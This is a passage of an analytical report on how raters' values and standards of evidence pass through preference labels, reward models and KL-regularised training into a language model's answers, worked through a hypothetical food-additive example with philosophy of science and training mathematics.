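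An experiment can fix the values by attaching points to each outcome. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries with an AI agent called Marvin. A player who relied on Marvin won a point if its answer was right and lost one if it was wrong, while a player who chose to look up the answer got nothing. As far as points are concerned, this sets *c* at 1 and *b* at 0, so players should rely on Marvin whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong.

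In one version Marvin was overconfident. In the first 20 rounds, only 66 per cent of his answers with phrases such as "I'm sure" were correct, and players relied on 81 per cent of them. Relying on an answer with a 66 per cent chance of being right earns 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, so a player who could not tell Marvin's good answers from his bad ones had reason to rely on all of them, although the researchers describe the players' behaviour as overreliance. We can say this only because the game set the penalty for relying on a wrong answer, information that an ordinary preference label does not include.

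### Hedged and confident answers

So far, the rater has had a value for *p* before comparing the answers. But a rater who has not read the studies has to estimate *p* partly from the answers themselves, and A sounds surer than B even without a phrase like "I'm certain". In the first part of their experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of Marvin's replies. The participants relied on plain statements nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and chose to look up about 90 per cent of the hedged ones.

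Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects judgments of accuracy. They added hidden instructions that made language models write more cautiously or more assertively, and told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The crowdworkers reported factual errors in 7.1 per cent of the cautious answers, 4.3 per cent of the ordinary ones and 2.2 per cent of the assertive ones. The researchers' careful check of a sample found errors in 12.5, 20.3 and 24.6 per cent. (All figures exclude refusals.) The crowdworkers therefore reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which probably contained the most.

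The sample contained only 300 answers across five styles, so the differences between styles may be partly due to chance. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. But neither point explains why crowdworkers missed about nine in ten of the errors in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though the researchers could not say whether assertiveness made answers seem better or quality made them seem more assertive.

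Experiments with users suggest the same. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, and some of the participants had help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but…", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less. They also got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. The experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly the turns that were wrong. Acceptance of these turns fell from 59 to 34 per cent, and estimates of their correctness fell by 17 points.

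Other features of an answer can affect *p*. *What large language models know and what people think they know* found that longer explanations made users more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some ways of displaying a model's uncertainty left people's confidence in the model's answer about the same but lowered their confidence in their own final answers, from 4.25 to as low as 3.96 on a five-point scale.

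The participants in these experiments were mostly using answers, not labelling them for training. Still, if a hedge lowers *p*, the reader's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, a rater could reject hedged answers without disliking hedging. The rater would apply the same values to both answers, and only *p* would differ.

Preference data show a mild aversion to hedges. Zhou and colleagues searched the datasets behind an open-source reward model for expressions of certainty and uncertainty. Hedges appeared in 4.47 per cent of the texts that raters chose and 5.02 per cent of those they rejected. Emphatic expressions were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95 against 2.72 per cent), so these raters apparently did not favour emphatic certainty either.

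More recent analyses find a less uniform pattern. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. They had a language model identify which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then measured how closely the votes matched its choices, on a scale from −1 to 1. Voters favoured answers with more confident statements (0.10) and slightly disfavoured those that admitted uncertainty or limitations (−0.05). They also favoured answers that the language model judged more factually correct (0.11), so some voters may have chosen confident answers because those answers were right.

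Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, compared seven datasets without choosing the traits in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks data down into a few recognisable features, on the differences between paired answers. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held equal. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered that chance by 14 percentage points. On Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points. But in PRISM, where participants were encouraged to raise contentious topics such as abortion and religion, definitive opinions lowered it by 8 points, and declining to give an opinion lowered it by 14.

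Movva and colleagues' result for PRISM does not necessarily conflict with Findeis and colleagues' finding that PRISM raters favoured confidence much as Arena voters did. The two teams measured different things, and an answer can confidently describe both sides of a dispute without taking one. Movva and colleagues also removed the questions they could identify as having objectively correct answers, so their figures reflect preferences on advice and opinion more than on factual questions, such as whether an additive causes tumours.

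The format of the task can also make a slight preference look strong. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026) demonstrates this with a language model as the judge. When the model graded answers one at a time, it did not meaningfully penalize hedging. When it had to choose between two equally correct answers that differed only in style, it picked the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. Human raters are less consistent, but the same logic applies to them. If two answers are otherwise equal, even a slight preference for one decides the label, which doesn't record how strong the preference was.

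### Reasons that raters write and reasons that others guess

A pattern in raters' choices may not reveal their values. In Community Alignment, another of the datasets that Movva and colleagues examined, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The raters seem to have been rejecting irrelevant material rather than expressing indifference to the environment. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the prompts asked, and 75 per cent of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A rater who picks B in the additive case could likewise be objecting to something in A that has nothing to do with food safety.

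Several projects have tried to learn about raters' values, but they collect different kinds of evidence. For *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers labelled the human values they saw in 6,501 items from HH-RLHF. They agreed closely, and found far more about seeking information and knowledge than about justice or well-being. However, the analysis covered both chosen and rejected answers, so it describes the values expressed in the texts rather than the raters' own. A rater may have chosen or rejected an answer that mentions justice for an unrelated reason, such as its layout.

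Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for the reasons behind raters' choices. They gave a language model 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena and had it suggest why each voter had preferred the winning answer. They grouped its suggestions into 21 categories, the most common being clarity, thoroughness and accuracy. Then they showed 50 other people some of the same pairs of answers and asked why the original voter had preferred the winner. These people selected the model's suggestion more than 70 per cent of the time.

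That is good evidence that the suggestions are plausible, but nobody asked the voters for their reasons. Someone guessing from two texts will tend to pick reasons visible in them, and rater 3's liking for processed food is not visible in either answer. So an observer would probably say that raters 2 and 3 both preferred A for its clarity.

In part of Community Alignment, raters explained their choices in their own words. Movva and colleagues used 5,000 of these explanations to check their method. For each pair of answers, a language model judged whether the rater's explanation matched any of the roughly four features that distinguished the answers. It found a match in 60.4 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for four features picked at random from those absent from the pair. The explanations therefore carry information about the choices, though about two in five matched none of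 the features. The researchers point out that the explanations are often brief and that people struggle to describe their own reasoning.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) pairs each participant's ratings with statements the participant wrote before seeing any answers. Participants described their values and guiding principles in their own words, and wrote two to five sentences on how an AI system should behave. An analyst can therefore check whether people who state a conviction rate answers differently from people who don't. A difference would suggest that the conviction had some influence, but that influence could have come through *p*, *c* or *b*.

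### Separating raters 2 and 3

The most direct way to separate them is to ask raters for their reasons. Rater 2 might write that a mistaken assurance about this additive would do little harm, and rater 3 that people worry too much about processed food. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a more structured method, in which people say which features mattered as well as which option they prefer. In its example, someone who says they like a mushroom for its colour and shape may reveal that its weight does not matter to them. Raters of the additive answers could similarly mark whether they had considered the studies, the harm of a mistake, the tone, or how they feel about industrial food, and the features they left unmarked would also be informative.

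Raters' stated reasons have the same weakness that Elliott found in scientists' reports of their own motives. Hosking and colleagues doubt that asking raters to justify their scores would fully reveal their biases. Their data also show that asking questions can change the judgment being studied. Crowdworkers who checked a text for specific errors before scoring it gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other people's scores did. A developer who wants to know raters' reasons should therefore record each choice before asking about it, though the question may still affect how raters approach the next pair.

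An experimenter could avoid relying on raters' introspection by showing them the same two answers with summaries of stronger and stronger studies, and noting when each rater switches from B to A. Raters may read the same summary differently, so the experimenter would also need to ask for *p* at each step. People can give such estimates. In the experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants assigned probabilities to possible answers before and after talking with a language model. The procedure would show that rater 1 has a stricter cut-off than rater 2, and that rater 4 never picks B. It could also identify a hopeful rater whose probabilities are higher than the evidence supports.

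Raters 2 and 3 would still switch at the same point. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need a second claim with similar stakes but no connection to the conviction, perhaps about a chemical in drinking water. Rater 2 would keep a cut-off of 0.5, while Rater 3, who has no wish to defend the chemical, would go back to 0.8. The comparison works only if each rater considers a false assurance equally harmful in both cases, which the experimenter would have to ask them about.

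## The developer: whose judgment a rater's label carries

Raters 2 and 3 give the same labels for different reasons, and the developer usually records neither reason. How much this matters depends on why the developer hired them. A developer may want raters to apply its own policy, report facts, or represent the public, and Rater 3's wish to defend processed food is a different kind of problem in the first case than in the other two. Coyne distinguishes these purposes as three "models of annotation" and argues that developers often mix them without noticing.

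### Three jobs a rater might be doing

On the extension model, raters stand in for a developer who has no time to judge every answer. They should choose the answer they think the developer would choose, and the developer can overrule them whenever it disagrees. A rater who prefers B out of distrust for industrial food has made an error, because that distrust doesn't affect what the developer would choose. If the developer would also have chosen B, the rater was lucky. When raters do the job properly, the reasoning behind the label is the developer's. For example, a rater told to prefer caution on health questions may pick B without any view about additives.

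On the evidence model, raters are more like witnesses. Their judgments give the developer independent reason to believe something, and Coyne thinks a developer who disregarded them would be irrational. The additive question fits this model, since one of his examples of a factual matter is whether a substance is toxic at a given dose. A rater's distrust of industrial food then enters the rater's own reasoning, and the developer receives biased testimony.

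Even a value in an indirect role can make this testimony hard to use. Rater 1 picks B whenever she puts the probability that the additive is safe below 0.8, while rater 2 picks B only when he puts it below 0.5. Douglas would see nothing wrong with rater 1's caution, but a developer who doesn't know the two cut-offs can't tell how much doubt a B from either rater expresses. The developer would learn more by asking the raters how likely they think the additive is to be safe.

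Hiring more raters does not remove a bias that they share. Coyne mentions Condorcet's jury theorem, under which adding jurors makes their majority more likely to be right, provided they judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each rater has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the correct answer, a majority of seven will be right about 71 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If a shared distrust of additives lowers each rater's chance to 40 per cent, the majority of seven will be right only 29 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 only 2 per cent.

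Raters can also supply evidence about what a community believes or prefers. A developer studying those views wants to measure the raters' distrust of additives, which misleads only if distrustful people are over-represented among the raters. But that distrust is not evidence about toxicology. If a developer found that most people dislike additives and therefore trained a model to doubt that this one is safe, the developer would be mistakenly treating a value as evidence, even though the raters had reported their views correctly.

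On the authority model, a label resembles a vote. It gives the developer a reason to act because of who the rater is, whether or not the rater is right. Coyne doubts that a single rater could have this authority, but a group might if it were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions. A rater who dislikes industrial food could then legitimately label on that basis, as a citizen may vote on it. One of Coyne's examples is "jury learning", a 2022 proposal to model each rater separately. The practitioner still has substantial power under this proposal, because they decide which groups should determine the result and in what proportion.

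Coyne adds that such representatives should have limited discretion. He would give them a say in whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, because declining raises questions of democratic legitimacy even though the winner is a matter of fact. For questions of accuracy, he recommends the evidence model. Hempel's formula suggests where to draw the line for the additive. Representatives could reasonably settle how bad a false assurance is compared with a needless doubt, which fixes *f* and *r*, but no vote can change the probability *p* that the additive is safe. A rater who simply chooses between A and B is judging both how bad each error is and how likely the additive is to be safe.

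### What laboratories asked of their raters

Coyne's clearest case of extension is InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model that OpenAI described in 2022. The researchers wrote, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When hiring raters, they compared applicants' judgments with their own and used 75 per cent agreement as a "soft" cut-off.

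This screen could easily miss a conviction about one subject. Suppose 5 per cent of the test questions concern food additives, and an applicant disagrees with the researchers on all of these but agrees on 80 per cent of the rest. The applicant's overall agreement is 0.95 × 80, or 76 per cent, which is enough to pass. If the researchers distrust additives, the screen will favour applicants who share their distrust. The labels will then match the researchers' view even if no rater has tried to predict it.

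The InstructGPT instructions also asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a request to apply company policy, the community's standards or the rater's own. Raters who read it differently would be answering different questions, and the reward model would learn from a mixture of their answers. He calls this fragmentation and thinks it may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

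Anthropic took another approach to the concepts "helpful" and "harmless" in 2022. Its researchers mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. They hoped the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lighter checking. Coyne classes this as the evidence model. Under such a policy, a rater who thinks industrial food is harmful can apply that idea of harm. However, the researchers discussed hard cases with workers on Slack, and Coyne thinks this diluted the workers' judgments with the researchers' own.

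Those policies are now four years old, and AI systems have since taken over part of the raters' work. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published with the models in September, still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude also ranks possible responses for use in training, guided by a document that sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes material from users, human trainers and researchers among the model's training data. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists both synthetic data and human-generated text, and the model's system card reports alignment improvements that extend to grading during reinforcement learning. Both companies publish specifications of how their models should behave. OpenAI's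 *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its specification a formal framework for model behaviour, while Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

When an AI system ranks answers by written principles, more of the judgment comes from whoever wrote the principles. Coyne treats the choice of principles as extension. But the system must also interpret each principle in particular cases, and for this it draws on its pre-training data. If a company wrote the principle "do not understate health risks", what the system counted as understating would still come largely from text by people who had never heard of the rule. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles, so the system extends that group's judgment instead of the company's.

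### The case for the developer as the reasoner

The main reason to regard the developer as the real reasoner is that it decides how to use the labels, whoever supplies them. Suppose that seven of ten raters prefer B, while the other three and the researchers prefer A. If the researchers' screening removes four of the seven, the remaining raters split three to three, although nobody has changed their mind. The developer also writes the instructions, chooses how to combine the labels, and sets how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers.

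The developer's staff can also do most of what a reasoner has to do. They have motives, can give reasons for their decisions, and can set a standard of evidence. But they seldom weigh the evidence about a particular additive.

The values behind an instruction to prefer caution on health questions can still play either role. One company might want caution because it fears lawsuits over false assurances. Those lawsuits would be a consequence of error, so the fear affects only *f*, the harm of a false assurance. Another company might want caution because users trust cautious answers and keep paying for them. It gains from a cautious answer whether or not the additive is safe, so its commercial interest plays a direct role. The two companies could issue the same instruction, and raters who followed it would produce the same labels.

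### Convictions that the developer does not know about

The developer looks less like the reasoner if nobody there knows about the conviction. Perhaps most of the raters who judged answers about food distrust additives, and no one thought to ask. Their distrust motivated their choices, but it seems to have been only a cause of the developer's decisions, as Keira's frugality was of Randall's choice of dog.

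*The Collective Responsibilities of Science* (Politi, 2024) summarises three conditions that philosophers usually attach to responsibility. A responsible agent has the relevant knowledge, is free to act without outside pressure, and intends to act as it does. The developer controls training but does not know that the raters distrust additives and does not intend to spread that distrust. The raters may know of their distrust, but they do not control how the developer uses their labels and may not intend to influence future users. It is therefore possible that no one meets all three conditions.

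However, Elliott notes that scientists may still be responsible for an unexpected consequence if they failed to foresee it only because they negligently didn't consider what could follow from accepting a hypothesis. Similarly, a developer could be negligent if it collected labels on health questions from people hired for their conversational skills and never compared those labels with a toxicologist's judgment.

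Negligence would make the developer responsible for the slant, but the raters' distrust still would not be one of the developer's reasons. A landlord who never has the boiler inspected is responsible when it leaks, even though he didn't want a leak. His neglect may show how he weighed the cost of an inspection against his tenants' safety.

The developer makes a comparable decision when it trains on its labels, because it accepts the hypothesis that they are sound enough to use. Hempel's formula applies here too, with *f* as the harm of training on biased labels and *r* as the harm of rejecting sound ones. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the labels are sound. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and using the labels is reasonable. If training on biased labels would be nine times as bad as rejecting sound ones, the threshold is 0.9 and the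 developer should look for better evidence first.

A developer that considers this and goes ahead has used a value in its own reasoning: the weight it gives to users' interests against the cost of better labels. That value is distinct from the raters' distrust of additives, but it helps explain why their distrust reached the model. If nobody at the company considered the matter, no such value motivated the decision. Ward's justifying sense still applies, because anyone defending the decision would have to argue that the labels were good enough given what was at stake.

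### Mixed motives and divided work

So far this report has treated "the developer" as a single reasoner, but it is usually a company whose members may want different things. Elliott raises this problem with an imagined research team in which two members use a method because they worry about the consequences of error, and a third uses the same method to bring about a particular result. He asks whether their published work would count as junk science. If the distinction between the two roles depends on motives, it gives no clear answer.

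Suppose three researchers at a company approve the instruction to prefer caution. Two think false assurances about health are especially harmful, and the third wants to hurt the food industry. The case for the instruction is as good as the first two researchers' reasons, whatever the third was thinking. If a majority was enough, the third researcher's hostility didn't change the result either, because the other two votes would have been sufficient.

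The same calculation can come out differently for raters. Suppose the majority decides the label, and six out of ten raters pick B, four because they worry about false assurances and two because they dislike the industry. Without the two hostile raters, the vote would have been tied at four to four. Their dislike was therefore decisive, even though most of the raters who chose B had a reason Douglas would accept. A developer who has only the ten labels can't tell that it was.

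The difficulty grows when a project has many stages. *Who ought to look towards the horizon?* (Politi 2024) describes a cancer project in Oslo structured much like preference training. Clinicians extract cells from consenting patients, and biologists test combinations of drugs on them. Bioinformaticians clean the resulting data, and statisticians use it to build models. The statisticians might not see a value that influenced how the bioinformaticians cleaned the data. Politi complains that philosophers who debate values in science rarely specify who in a research group holds them.

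Some medical research involves far more people. Freedman (2015), in *Group Accountability Versus Justified Belief*, cites the philosopher Kukla's description of a 2011 issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its five original research articles each had 6 to 27 authors, and appendices listed hundreds more collaborators. Kukla's *Author TBD* (2012) argues that work of this kind is in an important sense unauthored. In a later paper, Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla describe an "opaque fracturing of interests". Collaborators with different interests may apply different standards of evidence, which may leave no one able to vouch for a coherent justification of the whole study.

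Preference training can produce incoherent labels even if every rater is reasonable. Suppose two additives each have a 0.7 probability of being safe, and each rater prefers the answer that calls an additive safe only if that probability meets the rater's cut-off. For the first additive, the developer happens to assign two raters with a cut-off of 0.5 and one with a cut-off of 0.8, and the majority chooses the answer that calls it safe. For the second, the developer happens to assign two raters with a cut-off of 0.8 and one with a cut-off of 0.5, and the majority chooses the answer that doesn't. Each group has in effect applied the cut-off of its middle member. The developer now has labels that treat equally good evidence differently, and no rater would defend both.

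Elliott identifies another way divided work can go wrong. If some scientists offer the crucial evidence for a hypothesis only as good enough to act on, it would make little sense for others to believe the hypothesis on that basis. A rater may likewise prefer B because it is safer to tell the public, without believing that the evidence is weak. If the developer then counts this label as evidence that the studies are inconclusive, it relies on a claim the rater never made.

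Freedman replies to Kukla that other people's varying standards need not undermine one's own beliefs. She argues that how much evidence a person needs depends on how much the matter means to them. She imagines being a devoted Roger Federer fan and overhearing a stranger in a grocery store say that he has lost a match. Because the news would upset her, she needs more than the stranger's word, so she calls her partner, who confirms it. Her belief is now justified, even if the stranger was careless and her partner was joking. She concedes that accountability is a real problem for large research groups, but considers it a separate one.

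Her argument helps a developer that has done some checking. If it has compared the labels on additives with an independent toxicological review and found that they match, it can reasonably rely on them without knowing each rater's motives. A developer that has done no checking is in the position of the fan who believes the first stranger. Asking more raters who share the same distrust would not help much, because their agreement is not independent confirmation. Besides forming a belief, the developer releases a model that gives answers to other people, who can fairly ask the developer to account for those answers.

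### Whether a company can reason

If no individual can account for the result, perhaps the company can. Some philosophers reject this idea, arguing that groups have no minds and so cannot intend anything. Others, including Philip Pettit and Christian List, hold that a group can be responsible if it has a way of making decisions that does more than tally its members' preferences. By this standard, raters whose labels the developer combines by majority vote are not a group agent.

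Stephanie Collins, whose work Politi also discusses, makes the requirement more specific. She defines a collective as a group with a rational procedure for making group decisions that can take moral considerations into account. A coalition has no such procedure, but its members share a goal and are disposed to work together towards it. She calls any other set of agents a combination. Raters who work separately through an online platform are probably a combination, whereas a company with managers, policies and a review process could be a collective.

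A group's decision can differ from its members' preferences. Suppose a company requires a caveat in answers about an additive if the studies leave real doubt and a false assurance would do serious harm. A committee of three researchers votes on each condition.

| | Do the studies leave real doubt? | Would a false assurance do serious harm? | Own verdict on the caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | Yes | Yes | Require it |
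| Researcher 2 | Yes | No | Don't require it |
| Researcher 3 | No | Yes | Don't require it |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Don't require it |

If the company votes on the two conditions and then applies its rule, it will require the caveat, although two of the three researchers would have decided against it. The decision follows from reasons the committee has adopted, though only one member accepts both. It is at least natural to call this the company's reasoning.

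A rater's conviction could enter that reasoning if the committee considered it. Staff might notice, for example, that raters are much more suspicious of additives than toxicologists are, discuss it, and keep the labels because customers share the suspicion. The company would then have adopted the conviction as a reason and given it a direct role. If the labels go straight from the raters into training, the company has never considered the conviction through its procedure, even if it uses that procedure for other matters.

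Individualists can point to how institutions assign blame. Sprevak (2022), in *Commentary on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'*, discusses K. Brad Wray's observation that blame for malpractice in a scientific team generally falls on one person, which suggests that credit for scientific knowledge may belong to individuals too. Douglas also places responsibility with the individual scientist. But a slant in a model's answers, unlike most malpractice, may have no culprit. Politi cites work by Lefevere and Schliesser on cases in which responsible scientists make harmful decisions by following their community's standards. A rater who conscientiously follows a badly written instruction could be in that position.

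Treating the company as a reasoner need not excuse the people in it. Palermos (2022), in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations*, holds that research teams can be responsible as wholes, and explores two ways their members might still be individually responsible. In the additive case, someone wrote the instruction and someone decided that the labels needed no further checking. Both can be asked for their reasons even if the company made the final decision.

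### Shifting responsibility and correcting labels

Companies may have an interest in describing raters as more independent than they are. Coyne calls it misattribution when a developer's public account of its training does not match what it does. For example, a company might remove the panellists who disagreed with its researchers, then say that a representative panel of the public preferred doubtful answers about additives. Some of the responsibility would then appear to pass to the panel, although the company had kept most of the control. Coyne compares this to what other philosophers call "agency laundering" and suggests calling it "responsibility laundering".

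Coyne accepts that responsibility can shift to some extent when raters are independent. A developer that left qualified experts to judge the toxicology had a good reason not to interfere. On the extension model, all the responsibility stays with the developer. Coyne thinks this may be an advantage, because someone is then answerable for the harm a model does. One can check a company's account by looking at whether it overruled raters when it disliked their labels, because a company that did so can't easily blame the raters for the labels it kept.

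The remedy for a slant also depends on what the labels were for. If raters were supposed to apply company policy, the developer can correct their labels or replace the raters without finding out why they disagreed. If they were supposed to give evidence about toxicity, the developer needs a reason to think them unreliable before it does either, and the obvious improvement is to hire people who know toxicology. If they were supposed to represent the public, removing those who distrust additives would make the raters less representative.

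Coyne's main recommendation is to divide the task. Toxicologists could judge whether each answer about the additive is accurate, using a question such as "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" A representative group could decide how cautious safety advice should be, and the company could decide the tone. This would keep a public dislike of additives out of the judgments of accuracy, though not a toxicologist's own dislike. It would require more computing power, and the developer would have to decide how much weight to give accuracy, caution and tone. Coyne replies that combining everything into a single score already weights them implicitly.

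## The reward model: what training keeps of a rater's reasons

The reward model produces that single score. Raters' reasons affect it only through their labels, and two further calculations use those labels to change the answers users read. An example with three raters and two answers is enough to show both calculations.

### From labels to a score

Raters 1, 2 and 3 from the earlier example all put the probability that the additive is safe at 0.7. Rater 1 picks answer B out of caution, rater 2 picks A because they require less evidence, and rater 3, who is as cautious as rater 1, picks A because they want to defend processed food. The dataset now holds two labels for A and one for B.

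A popular way to learn from such labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out how it applies to language models. Each answer has a score, called its reward, and the probability that a rater prefers A depends on the two rewards:

P(A preferred) = exp(*r*A) / (exp(*r*A) + exp(*r*B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B))).

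The probability that a rater prefers A is a logistic function of the gap between the rewards. It is one half when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as A's reward rises above the other. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. Two of the three labels favour A, so the best fit gives A a probability of 2/3, which requires a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The gap would be the same whether the two raters who picked A did so after studying the toxicology for a week or because they liked its layout.

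Without the wish, rater 3 would have picked B along with rater 1, and the gap would have been ln 2 in B's favour. The wish reversed the result, but nobody could tell that from the number.

If the developer takes a majority vote first, the data contain one win for A and no dissent. The fit then keeps improving as the gap grows, and only the other training examples and the limits on training stop the gap from growing. Coyne thinks a majority label may be defensible for objective facts, for the reason Condorcet gave, but in this case it would discard the vote of the only rater who acted on a demand for stronger evidence.

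Rewards also have no fixed zero. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question changes neither the predicted preferences nor which trained model is best. A reward of 3 means only that an answer beats one with a reward of 2, not that it is good enough to give. Rewards can therefore reflect a standard of evidence only through comparisons, such as how an assurance scores against a more guarded answer to the same question.

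### From the score to the answers

The next step, training the language model with a penalty for straying, maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A large β makes moving expensive. The best possible result has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β).

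Suppose the reference model gives only two answers, A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. The odds of A are 2 to 3. With a reward gap of ln 2, training multiplies those odds by 2 to the power 1/β. If rater 3 had picked B, training would have divided the odds by the same factor.

| β | Factor | New probability of A | New probability of A if rater 3 had picked B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
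| 0.5 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.0007 |

At a β of 0.1, rater 3's wish decides whether users receive the assurance almost always or almost never. Such a value is not unusual, since Rafailov and colleagues tried settings from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment. A real reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so a single rater seldom matters this much. But a wish that many raters share could have the same effect.

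Raters also often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two projects in which raters agreed with each other 68 and 72 per cent of the time. Raters would agree 68 per cent of the time if every pair of answers split them 80 to 20. That split gives a reward gap of ln 4, which at a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the majority's answer over the other by about a million.

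Real training only approximates this result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that developers of large models do not find the exact optimum by listing every possible response. As β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward answers that the reference model could have given. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, predicts that in practice training at a small β tends to collapse onto fewer and fewer of the valid answers, at least when rewards only mark answers as valid or invalid. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. The figures in the table therefore show the direction of the effect and how large it could become, but they do not predict what a particular model will do.

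### Whether the reward takes the place of evidence

Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula for the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds on a hypothesis by a factor for how strongly the evidence favours it over its rival. In the training formula, the reference probability serves as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof that the two calculations give the same result. On this reading, training at a β of 0.1 treats a two-to-one split among raters like an observation that favours A by 1,024 to 1.

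Suppose that rater 3 doesn't want to defend processed food, and that raters 1 and 3 both pick B out of caution. Neither denies that the additive is probably safe, and both would have picked A if the probability that it was safe had been 0.85. The label omits that condition. At a β of 0.5, training divides the odds of A by four, as though someone had found evidence against it. On Hempel's view, the raters' concern about harm should affect the threshold for accepting the claim but not the evidence. Here the concern takes the place of evidence, so it has the form of a direct role.

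Dividing the odds of A by four also sets a threshold, because A remains the more likely answer only if its reference probability was above 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Raters 1 and 3 share this cut-off. If the reference probability were a fair estimate of how likely the additive is to be safe, the push against A would apply an ordinary standard of evidence, the same one that raters 1 and 3 wanted.

But the reference probability is the probability of saying something, not of believing it. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a language model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but its developers don't want it to assert the misconception half the time. Similarly, a reference model may write A with a probability of 0.4 partly because confident answers to such questions are common in its training text. The Bayesian calculation updates a distribution over texts. Korbak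 and colleagues describe its evidence as the assumption that the model is optimal under the reward, which is not evidence about toxicology. So, strictly speaking, no step in the calculation treats the raters' caution as a reason to think the additive is harmful.

The comparison with a threshold also fails because β does not come from the raters. At a β of 0.1, the factor is 1,024, so A would need a reference probability above 0.999 to remain the more likely answer, a standard no rater asked for. Developers choose β for other reasons. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety. Korbak and colleagues, who call their account preliminary, concede that it offers little guidance on such settings. If the trained model seems to apply an extreme standard of proof, the cause may be a setting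 that developers chose without considering the harm of errors.

### Rewards that contain a threshold

So far the reward gap has been a fixed number, but a reward model takes the question as input as well as the answer. A developer could add summaries of studies to the question and collect labels at several strengths of evidence. At a probability of 0.3 none of the original three raters would pick A, at 0.7 two would, and at 0.9 all three would. A reward model that could distinguish strong studies from weak ones could learn a gap that changes sign at 0.5, where the majority switches. The raters' caution would then matter less as the evidence improved, as it should in an indirect role. The threshold would still depend partly on rater 3's wish, because the majority would not switch until 0.8 without it.

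When a developer can check answers against a key, it can write the threshold into the reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a language model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its probability of being right exceeds λ / (1 + λ), which is Hempel's formula with λ as the ratio of the two harms. The paper suggests a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 0.99. This reward is only a rule with three numbers, so it sets the standard of evidence but the language model has to weigh the evidence.

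Training can lose a standard that the developer deliberately put into the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) studied training in which the prompt states the accuracy *p* that the user requires and a wrong answer loses *p* / (1 − *p*) points. The penalty is 1 point when the user requires 50 per cent accuracy and 9 points at 90 per cent. A common training algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of responses to each question and divides their rewards by the spread of rewards within the group. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this step makes a penalty of 9 indistinguishable from a penalty of 1. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, and models trained this way abstained about equally often whatever accuracy the user required.

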